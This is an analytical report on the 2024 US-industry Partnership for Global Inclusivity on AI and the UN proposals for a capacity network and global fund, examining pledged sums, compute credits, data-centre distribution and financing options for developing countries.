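# The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI and the UN Proposals on Compute Access and Capacity

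## The shortage of AI computing power and the announcements of September 2024

The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (the Partnership) is a voluntary arrangement between the US State Department and eight American technology companies, which promised in September 2024 to help developing countries gain access to artificial intelligence. It was announced in New York within days of two United Nations documents. One, by a group of experts, proposed a network of centres for sharing AI resources and a global fund to help pay for them. The other, the Global Digital Compact, is an agreement among governments. All three address the AI divide, the gap between countries that have the computing power, data and skills to build or use AI well and those that do not.

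### What compute is, and how developers get it

Compute is the computing power needed to train, adapt and run AI models. A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, and its developer trains it by passing data through it and repeatedly adjusting those numbers. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do it fastest because each performs thousands of calculations at once. For a large model, a developer links thousands of GPUs into a cluster in a data centre with heavy power supply and cooling. Adapting a finished model, for example to a local language, takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Running it takes a little compute for each question, which adds up when millions of people use it. "Access to compute" can therefore mean different things, and a country that cannot train a large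 model may still be able to adapt and run one.

Most developers rent their compute through cloud services, according to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000, works for five years and rents for $3 an hour. Renting it continuously for three months costs about $6,600. Three months is a twentieth of the chip's working life, so the same use costs an owner about $1,500 in hardware, plus electricity, building and staff. But the owner must pay the full $30,000 upfront, and comes out ahead of renting only after about 10,000 hours, or fourteen months of constant use. So a developer with one model to train and little to run afterwards does better to rent.

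The Advisory Body wrote in a footnote that it knew of a company in the global South (the usual UN term for developing countries) that had spent $70 million on a three-month run to train a large language model. The footnote said that owning the GPUs instead of renting them would have cost "many times less", but gave neither the company's name nor the prices. At the illustrative prices above, $70 million rents about 10,600 chips for three months, while buying that many takes about $320 million. On figures like these, the footnote is right only if the cost of owning covers just three months of the chips' life, not the whole purchase. Only a buyer that can raise the larger sum and keep the machines busy for years would get the saving. That is a reasonable argument for several countries sharing one set of machines, but a weak one for each country buying its own, since the experts also observed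 that compute can lie idle or become outdated quickly.

Some developers neither rent nor own hardware because a company gives them compute credits, which are vouchers for using its servers or models. Credits are an in-kind contribution, meaning a gift of goods or services instead of money. They are free to the recipient, and may be the only way for a university laboratory or small start-up to begin. But the company values them at its own prices. With the same round numbers, $1 million in credits buys about 333,000 chip-hours, and the hardware for those hours costs the company roughly $230,000. The recipient cannot spend the credits with a cheaper provider. When they run out, the recipient keeps whatever it has built or learnt, but no machines, and may have to rework its software to run it elsewhere.

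A cloud provider sets the terms of its service and can end it, and the provider's government may be able to force it to do so. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts, refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". It warns that countries relying on foreign models and clouds may be able to use AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers set during training) partly solve this problem, because the developer cannot take them back and sensitive data can stay in the country, but they still need computers to run on.

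Owning the hardware reduces dependence on foreign companies and governments but does not end it. An owner decides who uses the machines and for what, but must first obtain them, usually from abroad. According to the same panel, a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing equipment, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge production and Nvidia in the United States for the design of AI chips. Export rules can also restrict access. Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, describes an American rule of January 2025 that set quotas on advanced chips for most countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

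### Where the machines are

According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. That 10% includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the share held by developing countries other than China must be a good deal smaller. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, likewise put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. Countries that don't add computing power will fall further behind if spending continues at the rate Carnegie expects for 2026, when the biggest American technology companies are forecast to spend some $670 billion on clusters, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments will put into data centres worldwide.

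Researchers at the University of Oxford found large AI data centres in only 32 countries, a figure repeated in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Using the same data, the NZ Herald reported that more than 150 countries have none, while India has at least five, Japan at least four, and Africa and South America almost none. It also reported that US and Chinese firms run over 90% of the data centres that do AI work for outside customers. Even when a data centre is on a country's own soil, a foreign company may therefore set its prices and be able to switch it off.

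These counts do not all measure the same thing. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, high-income countries hosted 86% of the world's top 500 high-performance computing systems in June 2025 and 97% of those systems' combined capacity. The Bank classes China as a middle-income country, so at most 3% of that capacity can be Chinese, compared with 15% in the UN panel's count. The Bank counted supercomputers in general, which are used for weather forecasting and physics as well as AI, while the panel counted AI clusters. The panel's list is better for comparing countries' AI computing power, though it covers only publicly known clusters.

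The same caution applies to the best-known figure from 2024. The Advisory Body wrote that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a cluster in the top 300. It explained in a footnote that this was a proxy based on a general ranking of supercomputers, most of which have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI. It also cannot have been counting China as a developing country. The figure is best read as a rough picture of the time, though newer counts based on better data do not show a smaller gap.

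The experts had some evidence from an August 2024 survey on how much the shortage matters compared with everything else that poor countries lack. About 70 respondents rated the barriers that make it harder for lower-income countries to use AI for economic activity and development. Less access to compute scored 4.44 out of 5, poor technological and communications infrastructure 4.46, and weaker training of people able to build new models 4.38. These are opinions from a small group, and the differences are too slight to rank the barriers. The results fit the experts' view that compute is useless without talent and data. Closing the gap means paying for all of these, and for reliable electricity first. The UN calls this kind of help capacity-building, meaning training, equipment, data or advice that leaves a country better able to use, adapt, build or govern AI itself.

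### Who can decide what at the United Nations

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can make recommendations, ask for reports and set up new UN bodies, but its resolutions on a subject like AI do not oblige any state to act or to pay. The Secretary-General, António Guterres throughout this period, heads the UN's staff. He can convene experts and put proposals to governments, but he cannot commit their money.

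Guterres used the first of those powers on 26 October 2023, when he announced the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of an employer or a state. Their report reflected a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Because such a body doesn't represent states, it can be bolder than diplomats, but nobody is bound to take its advice.

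Here, the UN uses "compact" to mean a text that governments negotiate and adopt. The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is not legally binding, but it carries more political weight than a report by experts because governments agreed to it and can be reminded of their commitment.

### Two resolutions earlier in 2024

Before any of the September documents appeared, the UN General Assembly had twice agreed that the AI divide should close. It first did so in resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which it adopted without a vote on 21 March. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The resolution is mainly about safe and trustworthy AI, but the Assembly also resolved to bridge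 AI and other digital divides "between and within countries", according to the United Nations' account of the meeting. The machine-written summary in AGORA's *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists capacity-building among the measures the resolution encourages.

Resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, is entirely about capacity-building. China introduced it (JURIST, *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap*, 2024), and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, by Okolo's count. The text (UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, 2024) covers only civilian AI. It encourages the international community to increase financing and technical assistance to developing countries. Richer states, and developing ones that can afford it, are to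 do more through training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves every owner of technology free to decline. The resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China, as the target of American limits on chip sales, had an obvious interest in that wording, though the resolution does not mention export controls.

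The two resolutions had rival sponsors but state their central aim in almost the same words. The Chinese resolution gives more detail on the means, but it does not specify a sum or who would pay it, and it refers only to "infrastructure", not to computing power. In it, the Assembly asked UN agencies to help within their existing resources and said it looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report and to the discussions of capacity-building in the Compact. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025.

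### The announcements of 19 to 23 September 2024

On 19 September the Advisory Body launched its final report. The research institute IISD lists seven recommendations in the report, including a capacity development network and a global fund for AI. These were proposals to governments and had no funding yet.

On 22 September, at the Summit of the Future, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of aims, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Compact created no AI fund but asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing of capacity-building.

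On 23 September the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, launched the Partnership alongside the General Assembly's annual session (U.S. Department of State, *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity*, 2024). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The department put the commitment at more than $100 million.

Three of those eight companies also had staff on the Advisory Body. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google and one of the body's two co-chairs; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Nobody on the list worked for Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Meta or Nvidia.

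Manyika had the closest ties to both efforts. He sat on the Secretary of State's Foreign Affairs Policy Board from 2022 to 2024, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James M. Manyika*, and Zafar's account of the Partnership's launch, *US Announces $100 Million In AI Partnership*, cites him on Google's plans. Members served in a personal capacity, so their seats did not commit Google, Microsoft or OpenAI to the network or the fund. But each company had a senior person who knew the experts' design when it joined the separate Partnership four days after the design's publication.

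## The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI: what was pledged and what followed

The Partnership had three aims, which the State Department called compute, capacity and context. Compute meant wider access to AI models, compute credits and other AI tools. Capacity meant technical training, and context meant more local datasets, including some in indigenous languages. At the launch event, Blinken said that developers, researchers and innovators in low- and middle-income countries would be able to improve their own AI applications and adapt them to local needs (*Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, 2024). He did not promise any country its own data centres or chips.

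### What each company offered

The eight pledges are hard to compare because the U.S. Department of State's fact sheet lists new gifts together with existing programmes and, in Microsoft's case, ordinary business investment. The table below separates these three categories. Some of the money outside the Partnership goes towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 development aims that UN members set for 2030.

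| Company | New, or set aside for the Partnership | Other programmes and investment in the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits | Free training in cloud skills, and in AI for two million more people worldwide by 2025 |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models, for government projects | None |
| Google | $10 million, out of its larger programmes | $120 million for AI training worldwide; $275 million for AI work on the SDGs; undersea cables |
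| IBM | No separate sum | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology for environmental projects by the end of 2028; AI training for two million people by 2026 |
| Meta | No separate sum | More than $10 million in 2024 and 2025 to spread open-source AI, including its Llama models |
| Microsoft | No separate sum | More than $12 billion in 2024 and 2025 for data centres, connectivity and training |
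| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training | Support for nearly 5,000 start-ups, which received over $60 million in cloud credits in 2024 |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits for its models, through the new OpenAI Academy | None |

The department described Microsoft's $12 billion as a contribution to the Partnership. But nearly nine months of the two-year spending period had already passed, and Microsoft builds data centres to sell services from them. A nearby data centre can still help local users, for instance by letting them keep data in the country, but they have to pay for its services.

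Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also offered on stage more than $500 million in free digital technology and compute to over 30,000 nonprofits in the global South, or about $17,000 each. The fact sheet does not include this offer. If most of it were compute, it would far exceed all the other companies' credits, but Smith did not say how much was compute rather than ordinary software, or how much was new.

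Google's James Manyika told the audience that the company had announced its $120 million fund "just the other day", so Google did not create it for the Partnership. Part of Meta's money was for advertising credits, which may help a charity find users but cannot be used to run a model. Nvidia's representative, Ned Finkle, said its $60 million in credits came from its cloud partners, "many of whom are here today", so adding that sum to the other companies' pledges could count some credits twice.

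The amount of training Nvidia promised is also in some doubt. The fact sheet and Finkle both put it at $10 million a year. Berry's post on the company's own blog, *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*, put it at about $10 million and did not mention a yearly sum. Berry also listed Apple as a member of the Partnership, but according to the department it was not, so the blog post is probably the less reliable source.

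The third aim, context, had the least funding. Meta announced a 200-language translation project with UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face, and IBM pointed to datasets it was developing with NASA and the UN Development Programme. Neither company gave a dollar figure for this work.

### What the credits could buy

The fact sheet itemises only $12 million in new credits for cloud services or AI models: $10 million from Amazon, up to $1 million from Anthropic and an initial $1 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI offered access mainly through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers, with a charge for each use. A ministry could use such credits to run a service that answers citizens' questions, but not to train a large model of its own.

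Amazon's credits are more flexible because they pay for servers as well as finished models. At the illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour used earlier, $10 million rents about 1,500 chips for three months. The full $12 million is about a sixth of the $70 million that one company in the global South reportedly spent on a single training run. Divided among many small projects, the money could help many developers test, adapt and run models, but it was never enough to change where developers train large ones.

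### Where "more than $100 million" could come from

The department's fact sheet did not explain how it reached its total. It cannot have counted everything on the list, since Google's $120 million alone exceeds $100 million and Microsoft's $12 billion is far larger still. The total did include the government's share, as Blinken said that "we and our private sector partners are committing over $100 million". One possible reconstruction starts with the credits and adds the smaller sums.

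| Item | Millions of dollars | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Credits from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI | 12 | 12 |
| Google's money for the Partnership | 10 | 22 |
| One year of Nvidia's training | 10 | 32 |
| Meta's open-source programme | 10 | 42 |
| State Department money for the Partnership's aims | 10 | 52 |
| Other State Department money for AI | 23 | 75 |
| IBM's environmental programme | 45 | 120 |

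These figures add up to more than $100 million only if IBM's programme is included, and that programme runs until the end of 2028 and covers many kinds of expertise and technology besides AI. Without IBM, the department would have had to count four years of Nvidia's training to reach $105 million. Other combinations are possible, and the department may have used unpublished figures. On any of these readings, new credits for compute and models are a small part of the total.

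The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, read the announcement more generously. It praised the Partnership for "leveraging hundreds of millions of dollars in resources" and counted Google's $120 million among them. The smaller, itemised sums are a better basis for comparing the Partnership with a proposed UN fund.

Blinken said that the State Department and USAID, the US Agency for International Development, would spend $33 million on AI development. Only $10 million of this was for closing the gap in access and promoting the Partnership's objectives, including access to credits, and the department said only that it "intends to provide" this money, "subject to the availability of funds". It planned to work with Congress to secure the other $23 million for a range of AI programmes, including over $12 million for democracy, human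 and labour rights and justice, about $5 million for educational and cultural exchanges, and over $3 million for detecting disinformation and preventing online hate from leading to violence. Okolo therefore overstates the Partnership's funding by attributing the full $33 million to it.

### How to apply for help

The U.S. Department of State invited expressions of interest in this help in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Its one-page flyer asked applicants to respond by 31 January through a form on the department's website. The flyer's reference number suggests that the department sent it to embassies with a cable that month, leaving applicants less than a month to respond. The flyer repeats the figure of $100 million but contains no eligibility rules, limits on award size or selection criteria.

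*Apply Now* (Vota, 2025), a notice on the development technology site ICTworks, gives the most detailed account of the terms. Vota understood the call to be for State Department projects with at least one leader affiliated with a government. The project also had to need Claude subscriptions, credits for Anthropic's API, or credits for Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers Claude and other models. Vota thought the call was probably for Anthropic's $1 million.

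On 17 January, Turkey's Council of Higher Education (YÖK, 2025) instead told universities that the call was part of an initiative with $10 million from the State Department. Both readings could be right if the department planned to begin with one company's credits and add its own money later. But a university without a government partner could have applied after reading YÖK's notice, then learned that it was ineligible.

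Neither Vota nor YÖK named the people who would choose the projects. No award from the call seems to have been announced.

### After the change of administration

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, eleven days before the deadline, and ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid the same day. The department had made its $10 million conditional on available funds, so it could drop the plan without breaking a firm commitment. The government later closed USAID, which was due to spend $1.3 million of the other $23 million. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed diplomats and experts from its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. According to Okolo, the dismissals effectively split the bureau apart.

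In January 2026, Okolo described the Partnership's status as "unclear" and, later in the same article, called it "inoperational". Neither term establishes that the department formally ended the Partnership. The fact sheet is now in an archive of Biden-era web pages, but that isn't evidence either way, because departments archive most pages when the administration changes. Okolo also found that two related programmes were inactive. The Global AI Research Agenda, which Blinken released at the same event, was no longer operating, and AI Connect, a State Department training programme, had held no events since November 2024. Most likely, the new administration let the Partnership lapse.

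That would not by itself cancel the companies' pledges. Amazon can issue credits and Nvidia can run courses without the State Department. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation joined a 60-member coalition in September 2026 to improve AI in underrepresented languages. The coalition is separate from the Partnership, but its purpose is much the same as the Partnership's third aim. It hopes to reach more than three billion people in five years, and its secretariat will track each member's commitments.

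In its fact sheet, the department set no common measure of delivery and no reporting date. This matters because a company can issue credits that nobody uses, and people who start a free online course may not finish it. Larger investments can also be delayed. Okolo, citing the news site Semafor, wrote that Microsoft had not begun building a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya, which it had aimed to open in May 2026. The fact sheet names no individual projects, so it is unclear whether this one was part of the $12 billion.

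The State Department had trouble tracking partners' contributions even before this. The *Audit of Department of State Administration of Public-Private Partnerships* (2025), by the department's Office of Inspector General, covers partnerships active in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, so it leaves out this one, which began in the last days of fiscal 2024. The audit found that the department's database listed partners' contributions to a student-exchange fund as $0, while another column in the same entry showed $14 million. The entry for a project to deliver medicines in Africa also showed no contributions, although the project's documents listed more than $39 million. Officials often left the fields for expected and actual results blank, which the database allowed.

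The office responsible for the database told the auditors that in fiscal 2024 it had begun creating the record for each new partnership itself, so it may have recorded this one better. Even a good record of the companies' pledges, however, would not show what they delivered.

### From access to exports

The State Department kept funding AI abroad after the aid freeze but changed the purpose. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that emphasised exports to allies and partners, and followed it with an executive order that set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. The department's later calls for proposals fit this policy.

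The U.S. Department of State's *Technology Gateway Program (TECHGATE)*, with applications due in August 2025, offered up to $25 million to one American organisation to help foreign governments buy and use American and other "trusted" technology, partly as an alternative to subsidised Chinese products. AI is one of five categories, alongside telecommunications, cybersecurity, and general hardware and software, and it includes chips, storage and networking equipment as well as models. The programme could give a government something more lasting than the Partnership's credits, because the contractor would install the equipment, train local staff and help plan for later costs. The department would decide which governments qualified, based partly on whether they aligned with American policy.

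In 2026, the U.S. Department of State's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)* followed with a smaller call, offering $4 million for one three-year project to help other countries write AI strategies, change their regulations and train officials. Only organisations based in the United States could apply, whereas the department's earlier $3 million call on responsible AI was also open to foreign nonprofits. The new project could still supply cloud credits, but only for the officials it trained to practise with. Its stated purpose was to prepare countries that would "ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies". The department proposed to measure results partly by the number and value of deals, including how many involved an American company.

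Both calls drew on money that Congress had approved for fiscal 2024, the year Blinken announced the Partnership. So the department still had some money for AI aid after the freeze and chose to spend it on other things. The two documents do not show whether any of it was originally meant for the Partnership.

### Do credits create dependence?

When presenting the Partnership, Blinken said that making AI more inclusive is "not an act of generosity" but serves the interests of the United States and its firms, entrepreneurs and investors. Beyond the commercial benefits, he argued that rising temperatures, viruses and food shortages affect Americans too, and that countries with better access to AI can do more about them. He also said that useful ideas may come from anywhere, so giving more people the tools increases the odds that someone finds an answer to a shared problem.

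Okolo agrees that the United States has a strong interest in helping but argues that the help should build local capability "rather than creating dependencies". She writes that companies run programmes to meet business needs such as entering a market, and may withdraw them when strategy, profits or trade rules change. She criticises corporate programmes and technology exports in general, but her argument also applies to credits. A team that receives free access to Claude will write its software and train its staff around Claude, which makes it hard to switch when the credits run out.

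A researcher who uses the credits for a single study may lose nothing when they expire, but a public service needs compute every day. At the launch, Amazon's David Zapolsky described Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that reaches 1.5 million mothers and uses an AI help desk to answer their questions and refer those at risk. If a service like that ran on donated credits, it would need someone to pay for its compute once they expired.

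It also depends on how easy it is to switch. An application that only sends text to a model and receives text back can often use a competitor's model after some rewriting and testing. Software built around one provider's databases and security tools is harder to move. Okolo reports that African researchers are increasingly using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they cost less than American ones. This suggests that many users, or at least researchers, are not tied to American products, and that free credits may not win American companies lasting customers.

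Okolo's preferred example of help is from December 2024, when the US government invested $90 million, alongside Google and the Finnish investor Finnfund, in Cassava Technologies, an African company that uses Nvidia's technology. This means an African company owns the infrastructure, though it still has to buy the chips abroad. She also proposes exporting small open-source models that researchers can adapt, which would be quicker than building data centres. Meta's part of the Partnership came closest to this, since developers can download Llama and run it on machines they choose.

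The Partnership can't have made many organisations dependent on American companies, with only $12 million in itemised credits and no known awards from the 2025 call. The worry applies more strongly to the export programmes that followed, which explicitly aim to win customers for those companies.

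## The UN experts' design for a capacity network and a global fund

The Partnership offered American companies' products and training for a limited time. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed more permanent arrangements. Recommendation 4 was a capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres that would share compute, data and expertise. Recommendation 5 was a global fund for AI, which would collect money and in-kind contributions and distribute them partly through the network. The experts outlined both in about four pages and left most of the working rules to an AI office that they proposed creating in the UN Secretariat.

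### How a research team would use the network

Suppose a university team in a country without suitable computers wants to build an assistant that answers farmers' questions in their own language. The team has agronomists, two programmers and some local data, and plans to adapt an open model. It would approach the network's nearest centre. The experts wanted one or two centres in each region of the world. They designed the network for researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems in the public interest, so this team would qualify, but an ordinary software company might not.

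The centre would then find the team some computing time, either on its own machines or on another member's, with the AI office as broker. The team would share the machines with other users and probably pay a fee, since the experts expected "reasonable usage fees" to help cover maintenance and running costs. If the job took eight GPUs for three days, renting them from a cloud company at the price given earlier, $3 per chip-hour, would cost about $1,700. For a job this small, the team may need skilled help more than free chips. Shared machines would matter more to a team training its own model, or to a region with hundreds of such projects.

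The team would test the assistant in a sandbox, a supervised trial environment, before any farmer relied on it. The team could ask questions whose answers the agronomists already know, look for dangerous advice about pesticides and check that the assistant understands local dialects. The experts wanted the centres' training to include risk assessment and safety testing, so that a small team would not have to invent its own tests.

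The team could also draw on other centres' datasets and trainers, and one of its members might win a fellowship at a university or technology company. The fellowships could add to the loss of trained people from poorer countries, since a fellowship at a technology company can help someone get a job there. In the experts' survey of barriers in these countries, respondents rated that loss at 4.37 out of 5, about as high as the lack of compute.

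The Advisory Body did not say who would choose between teams when there was not enough computing time for all of them, or how much each could have. It expected the AI office to settle the network's governance and working methods in its first year. As early members it suggested the International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss initiative, and two expert centres that already worked with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The idea has had some support since then. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggested a similar AI centre and network modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. By the time of the India AI Impact Summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions for a UN network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

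### The "distributed-CERN" and the problem of unlike machines

The experts compared the network to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research near Geneva, where governments jointly pay for particle accelerators that few could afford alone. They called their version a "distributed-CERN" because it would have no central site. They wanted it to help national and regional centres grow, instead of concentrating hardware and talent in one place.

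The comparison with CERN fits cost-sharing better than it fits the motive for taking part. CERN's member states pay regular contributions towards machines they cannot rent elsewhere. The network's members would volunteer their capacity, and its users could often rent similar chips from Amazon or Microsoft. So the network would have to offer something a cloud company does not, such as lower prices, local datasets or advice from people who know the region.

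Low prices are plausible because some of the capacity already exists. A computer loses value whether or not anyone uses it, so its owner gives up little by lending it during idle hours. But the experts listed several obstacles. Different kinds of hardware do not work together easily, large jobs are hard to schedule, and weather forecasters must keep priority on the machines they use. Many existing supercomputers were also designed for occasional peaks in demand rather than for AI.

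Joining distant machines to train a single model is harder still. Each machine works on part of the data, then sends the others its adjustments to the model's numbers. In the simplest method, machines do this after every training step. For a model with 7 billion numbers, each set of adjustments takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A link of 400 gigabits a second inside a data centre carries that in about 0.3 seconds, while an internet connection of one gigabit a second takes nearly two minutes, during which the chips may sit idle. Mixed hardware makes the delay worse because fast machines must wait for slow ones.

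Researchers have found ways to exchange adjustments less often, and the Advisory Body suggested that the centres research methods for linking different hardware. The network could start without solving this problem. The team with the farming assistant, for example, needs just one suitable cluster for three days, and finding one only requires scheduling.

### What the fund would collect and pay for

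Governments, companies and foundations could contribute to the global fund. Besides money, they could give computing time, models, datasets, training or staff time, which the fund would offer to users below the market price. The experts wanted the fund to have an independent board with members from governments, the private sector, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. Scientific advice might come through the international panel on AI that the experts proposed in the same report.

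The fund would pay for shared computers where developers from poorer countries could train and adapt models, and for sandboxes to test them in. It would also pay for datasets that no company has a commercial reason to produce, a public collection of models, and research into connecting computers and models. All of this was meant to serve the SDGs. In the farming example, the fund would help pay for the cluster, the test environment and perhaps the collection of speech in the local language, while the centre would work with the team. The fund would also check independently whether such projects had worked.

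The experts aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide", which means giving every country enough to take part without trying to make them equal. They did not intend to guarantee compute that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and added that more compute might not always be the answer. They named no sum for the fund, writing only that a "relatively modest" one could help create a minimum shared infrastructure for training small and medium-sized models.

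The experts also hoped that the fund would give governments with different AI rules a reason to agree on common templates for handling data and models, and that working together would reduce geopolitical rivalry. This seems optimistic, because they acknowledged that rivalry was already discouraging scientific cooperation, and a modest fund gives the largest powers little reason to change their policies.

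### How the Secretary-General filled in the design

Guterres gave a cost for the fund in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the United Nations report that governments had requested in the Compact. He first sorted countries into five tiers, reasoning that private investors will not pay for the same things in a country without reliable electricity as in one with a thriving software industry.

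| Tier | What countries typically have | Likely sources of finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Few experts or datasets; unreliable power and internet | Domestic budgets, aid and philanthropy |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government; early pilot projects | Mostly the same |
| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized computing centres; new companies; a strategy in progress | Grants combined with development-bank and private money |
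| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use; national computing platforms and advanced cloud services | A similar combination |
| 4: AI developers | The ability to train large general-purpose models | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0, and on tier 1 where appropriate. Its goal there would be minimum AI capacity, the least a country needs to begin using AI on its own terms. This includes skills, compute, data, adaptable models, a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. Guterres expected the minimum to be similar in size in most countries at first. Many would start with the strategy, since 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had none in 2024.

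He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He did not say how many countries or how he reached the figure. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. Divided equally among them, the money would be $11 million to $33 million each. If a country spent a third of its share on chips at $30,000 apiece, it could buy about 120 to 360, before paying for a building or electricity. That many chips could adapt and run many models and train small ones, but the $70 million training run would have needed far more.

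Even if the fund met its timetable, benefits for the public could take much longer. Of the experts surveyed for the 2024 report, 21% expected AI to make a major contribution to the SDGs in poorer countries within three years, and about four in ten thought such a contribution was at least ten years away.

Guterres also had to explain why the world needed another fund, since a summit on AI in Africa had already resolved to create one of $60 billion. He replied that many such announcements did not identify a source of money, and that most covered only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere would "still not necessarily be covered" by the recent announcements. This is a fair argument for a fund open to every region, though it does not show that those 48 states have no help. Existing UN funds have little expertise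 in AI, struggle to attract private money and cannot always pay national governments directly.

The United Nations report also proposes two services that would not depend on the size of the fund. The first is a platform where funders would meet every quarter, compare plans and agree on how to measure results, though each would still decide how to spend its own money. The second is a system for matching in-kind contributions with countries' requests. If a company offered compute credits like those in the Partnership, the UN would look for a country that had asked for them and could use them. This would give recipients more say than the State Department's call for applications did. But the contributions are supposed to follow each country's national AI strategy, and most of the poorest countries did not have one.

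### Where the money could come from

Guterres expected governments and philanthropies to provide most of the money voluntarily. Because aid budgets were under pressure, he also suggested that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase.

Suppose the participating companies handle $1 trillion of these transactions a year. Then:

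- at 0.01%, they give $1 trillion × 0.0001 = $100 million a year;
- at 0.05%, they give $1 trillion × 0.0005 = $500 million a year.

At those rates they would need two to ten years to raise the first $1 billion, and six to thirty years to raise $3 billion. The contribution could therefore support a fund with other donors, but it would raise money too slowly to launch one alone unless it covered several trillion dollars of transactions.

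It would also be hard to get companies to join. A technology company could refuse to donate, or stop after a bad year, and would have good reason to if its competitors paid nothing. Guterres cited Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, from a charge on airline tickets. But governments impose that charge, so passengers cannot opt out.

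Another proposal was to issue AI development bonds, modelled on a scheme that nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years. Donor governments make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the programme receives the money immediately. Bonds bring spending forward without reducing what donors eventually pay. They suit buildings and power lines better than chips, because donors could still be paying off a 20-year pledge for chips that wore out after five years.

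Creditors could also cancel some of a country's debt if its government spent the same amount on AI. Donors would not have to provide new cash, but the government would have to fund AI from its own budget, where it would compete with schools and clinics for money.

### Adopting AI or buying compute

In November 2026, the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, questioned this kind of spending in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. It argued that heavily indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies and often measure their full cost poorly. It saw a better opportunity in adopting AI, by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use the technology productively. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly advises developing economies to adapt cheap, task-specific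 "small AI" to local needs instead of building frontier models.

Countries may struggle to recover the cost of a data centre by selling its services abroad. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware accounts for most of the cost and sells at world prices, so the cost of producing compute differs between countries by only 12% to 20%. Several developing countries can produce it cheaply, but small disadvantages in regulation, finance or buyers' trust can cancel out the savings from cheap electricity. The model covers exports, so it does not show that countries should not own computers for their own use. But it suggests a difficulty for the network's regional centres, because researchers in neighbouring countries would also have to trust the host with their data.

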